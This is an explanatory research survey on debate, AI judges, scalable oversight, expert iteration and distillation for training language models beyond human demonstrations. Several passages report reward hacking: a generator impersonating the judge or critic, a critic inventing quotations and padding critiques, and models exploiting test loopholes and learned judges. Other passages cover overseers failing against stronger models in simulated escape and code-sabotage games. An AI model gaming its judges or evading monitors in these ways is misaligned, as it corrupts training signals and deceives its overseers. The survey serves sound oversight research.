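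Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the 2024 work, the speaker recalled that an earlier AI judge had accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a better-calibrated judge and found that its accuracy rose as the debaters became more skilled. The judge still had no access to the story, so this result does not show that debate helps with answers that a judge can inspect but not assess.

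Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people recruited online. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the subject.

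| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain for single judges is less impressive than it looks, because debate moved people from below chance (50%) to 7.6 points above it. Some may have come to doubt a false belief without being able to tell which debater was right. The debate and consultancy groups also started ten points apart, so their gains are not directly comparable. The researchers calculated the votes afterwards from individual answers. When groups of people discussed the debates they had read, their accuracy hardly changed.

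The results on confidence may be more useful for selecting demonstrations. Judges who had read a debate were right in 61.3% of their verdicts. They stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in only 27.6% of verdicts, but 75.0% of those were right. A developer could keep only the answers that judges confidently accepted.

### When AI judges benefit

Human judgement is too slow and expensive to score millions of answers, so developers often use a model as the judge. In the study by Carro and colleagues, AI judges gained much less from the debates than human judges did. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 (not a statistically significant change) and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma-3-4B.

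Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. In their experiments, a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. No model had to defend an answer it would otherwise have called wrong. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no measurable effect in the other two.

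In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers can measure both conditions before relying on debate.

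Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is the most useful kind of improvement for choosing demonstrations, because the model is trained to copy each wrong solution that judges accept.

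### Training on the verdicts

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model on the verdicts, with a weaker model in place of the human judge. The generator, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition-style mathematics problems. The same model, prompted as a critic, argued that the solution was wrong. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then voted eight times on whether the generator's final answer was right. If six votes favoured the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training improved both roles while the judge stayed the same. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

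On new problems, the generator's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and at 74.7% when the judge also saw a critique. Replacing the judge with an answer key gave 77.3%, so the critiques closed about 45% of the gap between the unassisted judge and the answer key.

After the peak, the generator trained without a critic kept earning higher rewards while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. It had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training these appeared in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability matters more than the peak itself because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also warns that models trained by reinforcement learning can easily exploit AI judges of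 mathematics that have had no special preparation.

Reward hacking started even sooner when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

Critics can exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, although they left less room to explain subtle errors. With a weakened judge that could not reason before voting, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Adding a rebuttal from the generator partly made up for the judge's weakness, and the generator became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

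The generator can also improve even when the judge is less accurate. When Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the judge performed worse, but the generator improved about as much as before. They describe a similar pattern in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), where the generator improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. This is probably because a judge who rejects too many answers can still provide a useful signal, as long as right answers win more often than wrong ones.

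In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment studied selecting answers without training a model on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual reasoning, then 50 critiques of each solution. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that a weaker judge liked best raised the judge's approval but lowered the share that were correct. Showing the judge a critique of each solution removed this effect. But on the formal proofs, giving the model more time to think worked better than debate.

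Choosing the most persuasive critiques instead of typical ones made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, whose early trials with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. The amount of pressure on the generator may explain this conflict. A generator trained over many steps can learn to defeat a fixed critic, but choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions gives the generator little opportunity to do so.

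### Flaws hidden in long arguments

Debate works only if the honest debater can locate the mistake in the other side's argument, and a dishonest debater may be able to prevent this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with prime numbers.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can use a fast test to confirm that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal which range contains the factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find it. If the opponent has to challenge one range, it will probably choose a true claim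 and lose.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover still divides the claim into parts, but the opponent, called the estimator, only has to give the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part whose estimate it disputes, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Across 1,000 ranges, that implies one expected error, so the estimator can dispute the whole claim without identifying the false part. The prover cannot locate the factor either, so it cannot gain by correcting the estimate.

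*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the guarantee that, under stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to its dishonest opponent's. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the probability of its conclusion. The argument about 1,000 ranges is not stable, since lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% makes the conclusion very doubtful. Honest provers must therefore find arguments that tolerate small errors, but such arguments may not exist for every true claim.

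Guan and Hou tried to train models to debate in this way. Their prover and estimator each had about a billion parameters and argued about the answers to reading-comprehension questions. The training failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning, and the models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. They argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models actually learn, and that small scale alone does not explain it. Their experiment is weak evidence for this explanation, because the models were tiny by current standards and the prover received at most 20 rounds of updates.

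### Mistakes that the judge shares

Debate and critique can also fail without any dishonesty if the judge and the assistants believe the same wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, and the judge accepts all 80 right answers. If the judge also accepts a random fifth of the wrong ones, four of them enter the training data and make up about 5% of it. If ten of the wrong answers come from a misconception that the judge shares, the judge accepts all ten, plus two of the others. Wrong answers then make up 13% of the training data.

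Davidson and colleagues found that even models from different companies share mistakes. A person could catch some of these mistakes, but only if they are shown the question. In the experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people with AI assistance checked only the 611 examples on which a model's confidence was 0.75 or lower. This saves human time, but nobody checks the mistakes that the model makes confidently.

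Using different models as judges may help. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss the debates they had read. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which is within the range of chance. When the panels mixed models from several companies, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one in the panels of copies, but the reverse was true in the mixed panels. However, the researchers had instructed some judges to hold false beliefs, so these errors may not behave like those that models acquire in training.

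### Oversight across a capability gap

An assisted judge who can assess today's model may fail with a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as the gap widens. They had language models play games between an overseer and an opponent, and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo ratings, which come from chess, predict how often one player beats another:

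P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. In debate, more capable models were better judges, but they were no harder to judge as debaters, at least on the main set of questions. When the task was to hide a malicious change in a program, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers were more likely to produce a program that still worked, but they were no better at hiding their changes.

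If one overseer cannot handle the whole gap, developers could cross it in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. In a hypothetical game, let an overseer have a 500-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and let the target model be 500 points stronger. If each point of general ability adds one point in either role, the formula gives:

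| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 65% |
| 3 | 87% | 66% |
| 5 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 93% | 49% |

More steps make each one safer but add another chance to fail, so the best number here is three.

Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success in each game across a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for that game. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% for detecting malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developer. A judge who picked a side at random would be right half of the time in debate, so its higher figure does not mean it worked better than the others.

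These estimates come from simplified games in which researchers instructed the models to be deceptive. The estimates also treat each step as independent. If an overseer misses a problem in one model, the problem may pass to the next overseer, and multiplying the separate chances would then overstate the safety of the whole chain.

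## Search and automatic checks

A persuasive wrong answer can fool a human or AI judge, but not a program that counts the points at the end of a game of Go or compares a piece of code's output with the correct output. Tasks with automatic checks like these provide the strongest evidence that models can learn from better demonstrations than people could give them. The model, or a search program built around it, makes many attempts, and the rules of a game, a proof checker, a set of tests or a known answer determines which ones the model learns to copy.

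### What a check adds

Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. A batch of 100 answers will contain about one right answer, but the model may not be able to tell which one it is, because it can judge them only by what it has already learned. An exact check finds the right answer whether or not the model could have recognised it. Picking one of 100 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information, which here come from outside the model. Training on the chosen answer stores some of that information in the network.

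The checks differ in how much people must already know:

| Check | What people supply | What nobody has to know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | The rules | Which moves are good |
| Proof checker | The statement to prove and the rules of logic | The proof |
| Unit tests | Inputs and the outputs they should give | The program |
| Known answer | The problem and its final answer | The reasoning |

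If a problem has a known answer, somebody has usually solved it already. Checking against that answer can select worked solutions that are better than the ones people have written, but only for problems that people can solve. A proof checker works just as well on a theorem that nobody has proved.

The rules of Go add information even though every player knows them. They determine which moves win, but working this out for a given position could take more computation than any player can do. A search does a small part of that computation, and the network learns the result.

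### Expert iteration

Anthony and colleagues tested expert iteration on Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons. One tries to connect the top edge to the bottom and the other the left edge to the right. The amplified system, a Monte Carlo tree search, repeats three steps:

1. From the current position, follow promising moves to a position that the search has not yet recorded.
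2. Play random moves from there to the end of the game and see who wins.
3. Add the result to the record of every move along the path.

After 10,000 of these simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often. In step 1, it picks the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = wins(a) / visits(a) + c · √(ln(total visits) / visits(a))

The first term is larger for moves that have done well, and the second is larger for moves with few visits. Suppose there are two moves and c = 0.25. A move with 60 wins in 100 visits scores 0.65, and one with 7 wins in 10 visits scores 0.87, so the search tries the second one again. The random games contain no expertise, and their results depend only on the rules, but the average of thousands of them is a useful guide.

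A neural network then learns to predict how often the search tries each move. To improve the next search, the program adds a bonus to the score:

100 · p(a) / (visits(a) + 1)

Here p(a) is the probability the network gives the move. If that probability is 30%, the bonus is 15 after one visit and 0.03 after 1,000. The early simulations are therefore guided mainly by the network, and later ones by the results of the games.

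The trained network, with no search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. Combining the network with the search beat the original search in 97% of games. Doubling the simulations in the original search gave a win rate of only 56%, so adding the network helped far more than adding computing time alone.

Later networks comfortably beat the search-based players from earlier in training. The final system, which learned without human games, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, and 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many simulations. A newer version of MoHex was considerably stronger but was not available for a match.

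### AlphaGo Zero and the programs that learned from people

DeepMind developed much the same algorithm independently for Go, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe. AlphaGo Zero's network gives both a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of who will win. The estimate replaces the random games in step 2 of the search. For each move of a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which yield improved move probabilities π. When the game ends, the rules give the winner, z, as +1 or −1. Apart from a small penalty against overfitting, the training loss is

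(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log p(a)

The first term corrects the network's estimates against real results, and the second trains the network to copy the search. Without the first term, the search could drift towards positions that the network overrates.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0.

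A network of the same design, trained to predict moves from human games, predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did. AlphaGo Zero still beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The network that resembled people more closely was the weaker player, which is the demonstrator ceiling in practice.

A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. The researchers rated it against earlier programs on the Elo scale, with five seconds per move:

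| Player | Human data in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

The most informative comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and hand-designed inputs. Zero beat Master 89–11. Because the two programs differed in both respects, the result is only moderate evidence that human data held Master back. Master had itself beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so a program that starts from human demonstrations can still surpass people if it then learns from search.

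AlphaGo Zero only partly retraced human learning. It rediscovered standard corner sequences but later favored previously unknown variants. It also took a long time to learn "ladders", a type of capture that human beginners learn early.

After millions of games, the network was still 2,130 points weaker without search than with it, as the last row of the table shows. Distillation had produced a strong player, but superhuman play still needed search during the game.

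### Language models and known answers

Language models have no game tree to search, so researchers began more simply, by sampling worked solutions and keeping those that reached the known answer. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J a few worked examples and had it reason about thousands of training questions. They kept the reasoning that led to correct final answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the new model to write the next set.

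Questions that the model never solves add nothing to such a loop. For these questions, the researchers gave the model the answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training.

| GPT-J | Common-sense questions | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt only | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
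| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on the common-sense questions after fine-tuning on answers alone. The mathematics scores more than tripled, though they are very low by current standards. A single round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. After the researchers introduced longer sums into training, the model could also solve many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never seen.

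Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, used a similar loop, ReST-EM, with Google's larger PaLM 2 models. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. The researchers kept solutions that matched the known answer or passed the unit tests, up to ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. In each round they fine-tuned the original model, which preserved its performance on related tasks better than continuing from the previous round's model.

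The largest model gained about six percentage points on both mathematics and programming. On about 5,000 mathematics questions, training on one of the model's own correct solutions per question gave higher scores than training on one human solution per question. The researchers suspect this is because the model's solutions resemble text it would already write, as Chandra and colleagues later argued.

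Repeating the loop worked slightly better than sampling more solutions in one round. The largest model reached 41.9% on the mathematics problems after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many solutions per problem. On the smaller programming set, a second round made the model worse, probably because it overfit.

Singh and colleagues also checked whether training had only made the model's existing solutions come up in fewer attempts. The trained model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts they tried, although the gap was usually widest at one attempt. This result is more encouraging than those of Qi and colleagues and of *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*. But it does not prove that the trained model could do anything new, because the original might catch up if given more attempts.

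### DeepSeek-R1

ReST-EM collects a whole set of answers before training on any of them. Standard reinforcement learning alternates between collecting answers and training in much smaller steps, so each new batch of answers comes from a more recent model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used standard reinforcement learning on a large scale, as it reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had no fine-tuning on demonstrations at all. The developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked the final result and the format. The training method compares each answer's reward r with the rest of its group:

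advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and that, ignoring the reward for format, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

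Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy on single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A vote among several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's score. The model also began, without being told to, to write much longer reasoning in which it checked its work and tried alternatives.

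That score was remarkable in January 2025 but no longer is. Lee and Liang's 4-billion-parameter model came within nine points of it on the 2026 AIME.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce the more usable DeepSeek-R1, the developers went back to demonstrations, most of them written by models:

1. They collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning as a starting point.
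2. They applied reinforcement learning with automatic checks and a reward for keeping to one language.
3. The resulting model wrote many candidate solutions. The developers kept the best, added material on other tasks, and fine-tuned on the mixture.
4. They applied reinforcement learning again, now also using models of human preferences.

The third stage is a round of amplification and distillation. It used about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover DeepSeek-R1. People had gone from showing how to solve problems to deciding what a readable solution looks like. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language made its solutions more readable but slightly lowered its performance.

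### Proofs and programs in 2025 and 2026

Many recent projects use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small trusted program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. An AI prover can therefore generate many proofs and keep only the valid ones, without needing a reference solution.

*Compile to Compress* (2026) trains a prover to repair its own mistakes. The prover attempts a problem, receives Lean's error messages, and revises its latest failed attempt until it succeeds or uses up its budget. The successful repairs and the proofs that worked the first time become demonstrations. The process has to continue throughout training because a prover that has learned to fix its old mistakes starts to make different ones.

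The same check can also be used to improve proofs that are already valid. *LeanPolish* (2026) describes several systems that shorten or restructure such proofs, two of which trained 7-billion-parameter models by expert iteration. It also warns that gains from the search and the checker may be wrongly attributed to the trained model. Its own experiments therefore include untrained models with the same search, a comparison that is necessary to support any claim about self-improvement.

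For the strongest provers, it is hard to tell how much each technique contributes. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) attributes the accuracy of Goedel-Prover-V2, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover to a combination of expert iteration, reinforcement learning and large amounts of computation per problem. Goedel-Code-Prover applies the method to software. It learns to break the claim that a program is correct into smaller statements that Lean's kernel can check, much as H divides questions in iterated amplification.

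Outsiders know even less about the leading commercial models. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord could cite only suggestions that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had learned from many runs of its predecessor, o1. Such models' high scores in mathematics are consistent with the idea that training on checked, machine-made solutions works very well, but laboratories publish too little about their training data to show how much this method contributed.

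### Ord's argument for repeated self-improvement

In his essay, Ord considers what would happen if developers used most of their additional computation to produce training data. He uses a rough rule that a tenfold increase in computation per answer is worth as much as roughly a fivefold increase in computation for initial training. A hundredfold increase per answer would then be worth a 25-fold increase in initial training. If a new model were trained on the amplified answers, the extra computation would be needed only once, to produce the training data.

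The developer could then amplify the new model and repeat the process, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Ord thinks progress could be rapid, because each round might take much less time than training a new model from scratch. He says this is arguably a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities. He is particularly concerned that it could happen inside a company, out of sight of the public and of regulators whose rules apply only once a model is released.

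Ord does not predict that this will work. He lists several ways it could fail:

- The gains might level off after a few rounds.
- Each new model might have to be much larger to absorb what the last amplified system could do.
- The rounds might take too long, or too many of them might be necessary.
- Solving the engineering problems might take years.

The computation needed to get right answers depends heavily on how often the model succeeds. In a simplified accounting, Ord treats computation as proportional to the size of the model times the number of tokens, and assumes that initial training uses about 10¹³ tokens. Suppose a developer has a million problems and makes 100 attempts at each, with 10,000 tokens per attempt. This takes 10¹² tokens, a tenth of the total for initial training. If the problems are harder and the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 100, getting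 the same number of right answers takes ten times as many tokens, which equals the total for initial training.

Some later evidence supports the worry about diminishing returns. Even with an exact checker, the loop in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* did not expand what the model could find. However, Wu and Raghunathan got a stalled model to improve again by adding comments and revisions, so a plateau may be due to a particular procedure rather than the loop in general. Both experiments were far smaller in scale than Ord had in mind.

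AlphaGo Zero also had an endless supply of new training problems, which language models lack. Every game against itself produced new positions at about its own level and a result, whereas ReST-EM depended on a few thousand problems collected by people. Developers can generate some problems automatically. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* includes a system that turns public programming problems into new programs with formal specifications, and it can produce more of them with more computation. It is harder to see where an endless supply of useful, checkable problems would come from in history or economics.

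### Loopholes, lucky answers and tasks without a check

An automatic check enforces what somebody wrote down, which may not be what they wanted. If the tests for a sorting program contain only three lists, a program that stores those three answers will pass. Formal proof has the same problem. If the specification says only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Lean would accept a valid proof of this.

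Loopholes do the most damage on the hardest problems. If a model finds a real solution once in 1,000 attempts and a loophole once in 100, ten of every eleven accepted answers exploit the loophole. Training on these answers then makes the model use the loophole even more often.

Right answers can also come from wrong reasoning. Suppose a model can solve 10% of a set of questions with five options each, and guesses the rest at random. It gets about 28% right, and nearly two thirds of the reasoning that passes the filter comes from lucky guesses. The risk is smaller for problems with numerical answers, but it remains. Zelikman and colleagues sampled GPT-J's answers more randomly to get more training data, and found that many more right answers came with wrong reasoning. On addition problems, the written steps eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Giving the model the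 answer as a hint carries a similar risk, since it can write almost anything and then state that answer. Singh and colleagues left out hints for this reason.

Many valuable tasks have no automatic check. Ord suggests that a developer could still generate many essays, have the model edit them over several rounds, and keep the most original and insightful ones. A person or a model would still have to judge which essays those were. DeepSeek's developers avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because their models had learned to exploit them. They had no alternative for general requests, but they used preference scores in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

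## Training the model on the amplified answers

The next round starts only from what the model learns from the amplified answers, however good they are. Researchers call the source of the answers the teacher and the model in training the student, even when the teacher is the same model with more time or help. The share of the teacher's advantage that the student gains through training (k in the formula for a round) depends on how much of the teacher's work the student is trained to copy, and on whether it can answer well without the rest.

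### Answers, reasoning and probabilities

Take 47 × 86 again, which the teacher works out as 3,760 + 282. A developer can use this work in several ways:

| Form of distillation | What the student trains on | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 4,042 | Questions and answers |
| Full reasoning | Both products, the sum and 4,042 | A written record of the work |
| Teacher's probabilities | The same text, with the teacher's probability for each possible token at every point | Access to the teacher's numerical output |
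| On-policy distillation | The student's own attempt, with the teacher's probabilities at every point | The same access, for text the teacher did not write |

Training on final answers requires the most compression. The student has to produce 4,042 without written working, so it must either remember the product or find a much shorter way to calculate it. Iterated amplification trains X this way. A student trained on full reasoning can write as many steps as the teacher's solution contains, and only has to do without the teacher's failed attempts, votes and checks. This is usually easier, and in the STaR experiments GPT-J gained more from training on reasoning than from training on answers alone.

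A written demonstration shows only one token at each point, although the teacher may have given that token a probability of 70%, a second one 20% and a third 10%. Training on the probabilities gives the student all three numbers at once. To estimate the 20% from text alone, the student would need many samples from the same point, and even 100 would typically leave an error of about four percentage points. Training on the probabilities mainly reduces the amount of data needed. With enough samples, the two methods have the same target, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a model-training service.

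Many amplified systems don't give a probability for each possible next word. A vote among 64 answers or a debate before a judge produces a finished text, and there is no simple way to calculate those probabilities for the whole procedure. The search in AlphaGo Zero does give a probability for every move. With language models, developers who want probabilities usually amplify a single model by adding helpful information to its context.

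### How small mistakes grow over a long task

Demonstrations cover only the situations the teacher reached. When the student works alone, it continues from its own earlier steps, and one mistake can put it in a situation the training data never covered, where more mistakes are likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

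To see why, take a task of T steps and a student that errs with an average probability e per step in the situations the teacher reaches. Assume the worst, that one mistake ruins every later step. A mistake on the first step then costs T steps, a mistake on the second costs T − 1, and so on. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected loss is at most

e · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = e · T(T + 1)/2

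The loss can be about twice as large if the mistakes come early. If the average error rate over T steps is e, the whole risk, eT, can fall on the first step, where a mistake means losing all T steps. The expected loss is then eT · T = eT², which is the general bound.

Now suppose that the teacher corrects the student in the situations the student itself reaches, and that this brings the error rate there down to e. The student makes eT mistakes on average. If a single mistake costs at most u steps when the teacher takes over afterwards, the loss is at most u · eT. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved this second bound. For e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bounds are:

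| Training | Cost of one mistake | Bound on expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | Up to all remaining steps | eT² = 10 steps |
| Correction in the student's own situations | 1 step | eT = 0.1 steps |
| Correction in the student's own situations | Up to 5 steps | 5eT = 0.5 steps |
| Correction in the student's own situations | Up to all 100 steps | eT² = 10 steps |

Correction therefore offers no guaranteed advantage when mistakes cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

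Ross and colleagues also quote an exact formula for a task that works roughly like this. A student has to write the letter A 100 times by copying the last letter it wrote, with a 0.1% chance of switching between A and B at every step. After one slip, every letter is wrong until a second slip reverses the first. The expected number of wrong letters is about 4.7, compared with 0.1 if someone corrected the text after every letter.

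Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the corrections in rounds:

1. Train the student on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the student do the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each one.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the student, and return to step 2.

DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on both a racing game and Super Mario Bros. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program, which, like an amplified model, could provide answers for as many situations as the student's mistakes led to.

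These formulas are bounds, and ordinary copying often does much better. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied students trained with the same kind of objective as language models. If the teacher always acts the same way in a given situation, and the student is flexible enough to represent the teacher's policy, the loss from a fixed number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to the task length T, so doubling the length doubles the loss instead of quadrupling it. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the student relatively worse.

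But language models usually pick tokens partly at random, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the teacher acts partly at random. It is also unclear how much correction helps in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, a student that can question the teacher does no better than one that only copies. Sriraman and colleagues, however, found that questioning has a very large advantage when the demonstrations contain random errors. The two results rest on different assumptions, and someone training a model for a real task rarely knows which assumptions fit it better.

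### Correcting the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger to language models, with the teacher's probabilities serving as the corrections. Let p be the student's probability for a token and q the teacher's. Ordinary copying minimises the forward divergence, and on-policy distillation commonly minimises the reverse one:

forward: sum over tokens of q · log(q/p)

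reverse: sum over tokens of p · log(p/q)

Developers often look only at the token the student wrote and apply a penalty of log(p/q), where p is the probability the student gave that token and q is the probability the teacher gave it. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If both gave it 50%, there is no penalty.

Thinking Machines Lab shows the penalties for a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the correct answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty, since it followed predictably from the preceding text. By contrast, reinforcement learning with an answer key can detect that the final answer is wrong but not where the reasoning failed.

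This detailed feedback can save a lot of computation. The developers of Qwen3 reported the following results for an 8-billion-parameter student, which Thinking Machines Lab reproduces:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 55.0% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

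In the company's replication, on-policy distillation raised a student's score from 60% to 70%. The company estimates that further fine-tuning on the teacher's text would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation, but it extrapolated that figure instead of running the training. The teachers in these experiments were separate, better-trained models, so the students were not improving themselves.

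The student can even outperform its teacher. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which the teacher, a small model fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics, scored 20.5%. The student, a copy without that fine-tuning, started at 14.4% and finished above the teacher's score, with the best results coming from on-policy training.

On-policy distillation has a weakness when the student almost never writes the right answer, because the teacher can score only what the student writes. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, analyse a related problem with several teachers. The forward divergence leads to the ordinary average of their probabilities. The reverse one leads to the geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities together, takes the root and rescales. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the first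 teacher gives the right one 97% and each of the others 1%. The probability that the student learns for the right answer then depends on the second teacher:

| Second teacher | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all four answers 25% | 61% | 77% |
| Gives one wrong answer 99.97% and the others 0.01% | 49% | 9% |

A teacher that spreads its probability evenly has little effect on the geometric mean, but one that is confident in a wrong answer can almost rule out the right one. Di and colleagues suggest treating the student's starting state as one of the teachers. On this view, on-policy distillation preserves what the student already does well but has trouble correcting its confident errors. This may be why developers usually fine-tune on the teacher's text first, so that the student gives the necessary tokens enough probability to sample them, and then switch to on-policy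 distillation.

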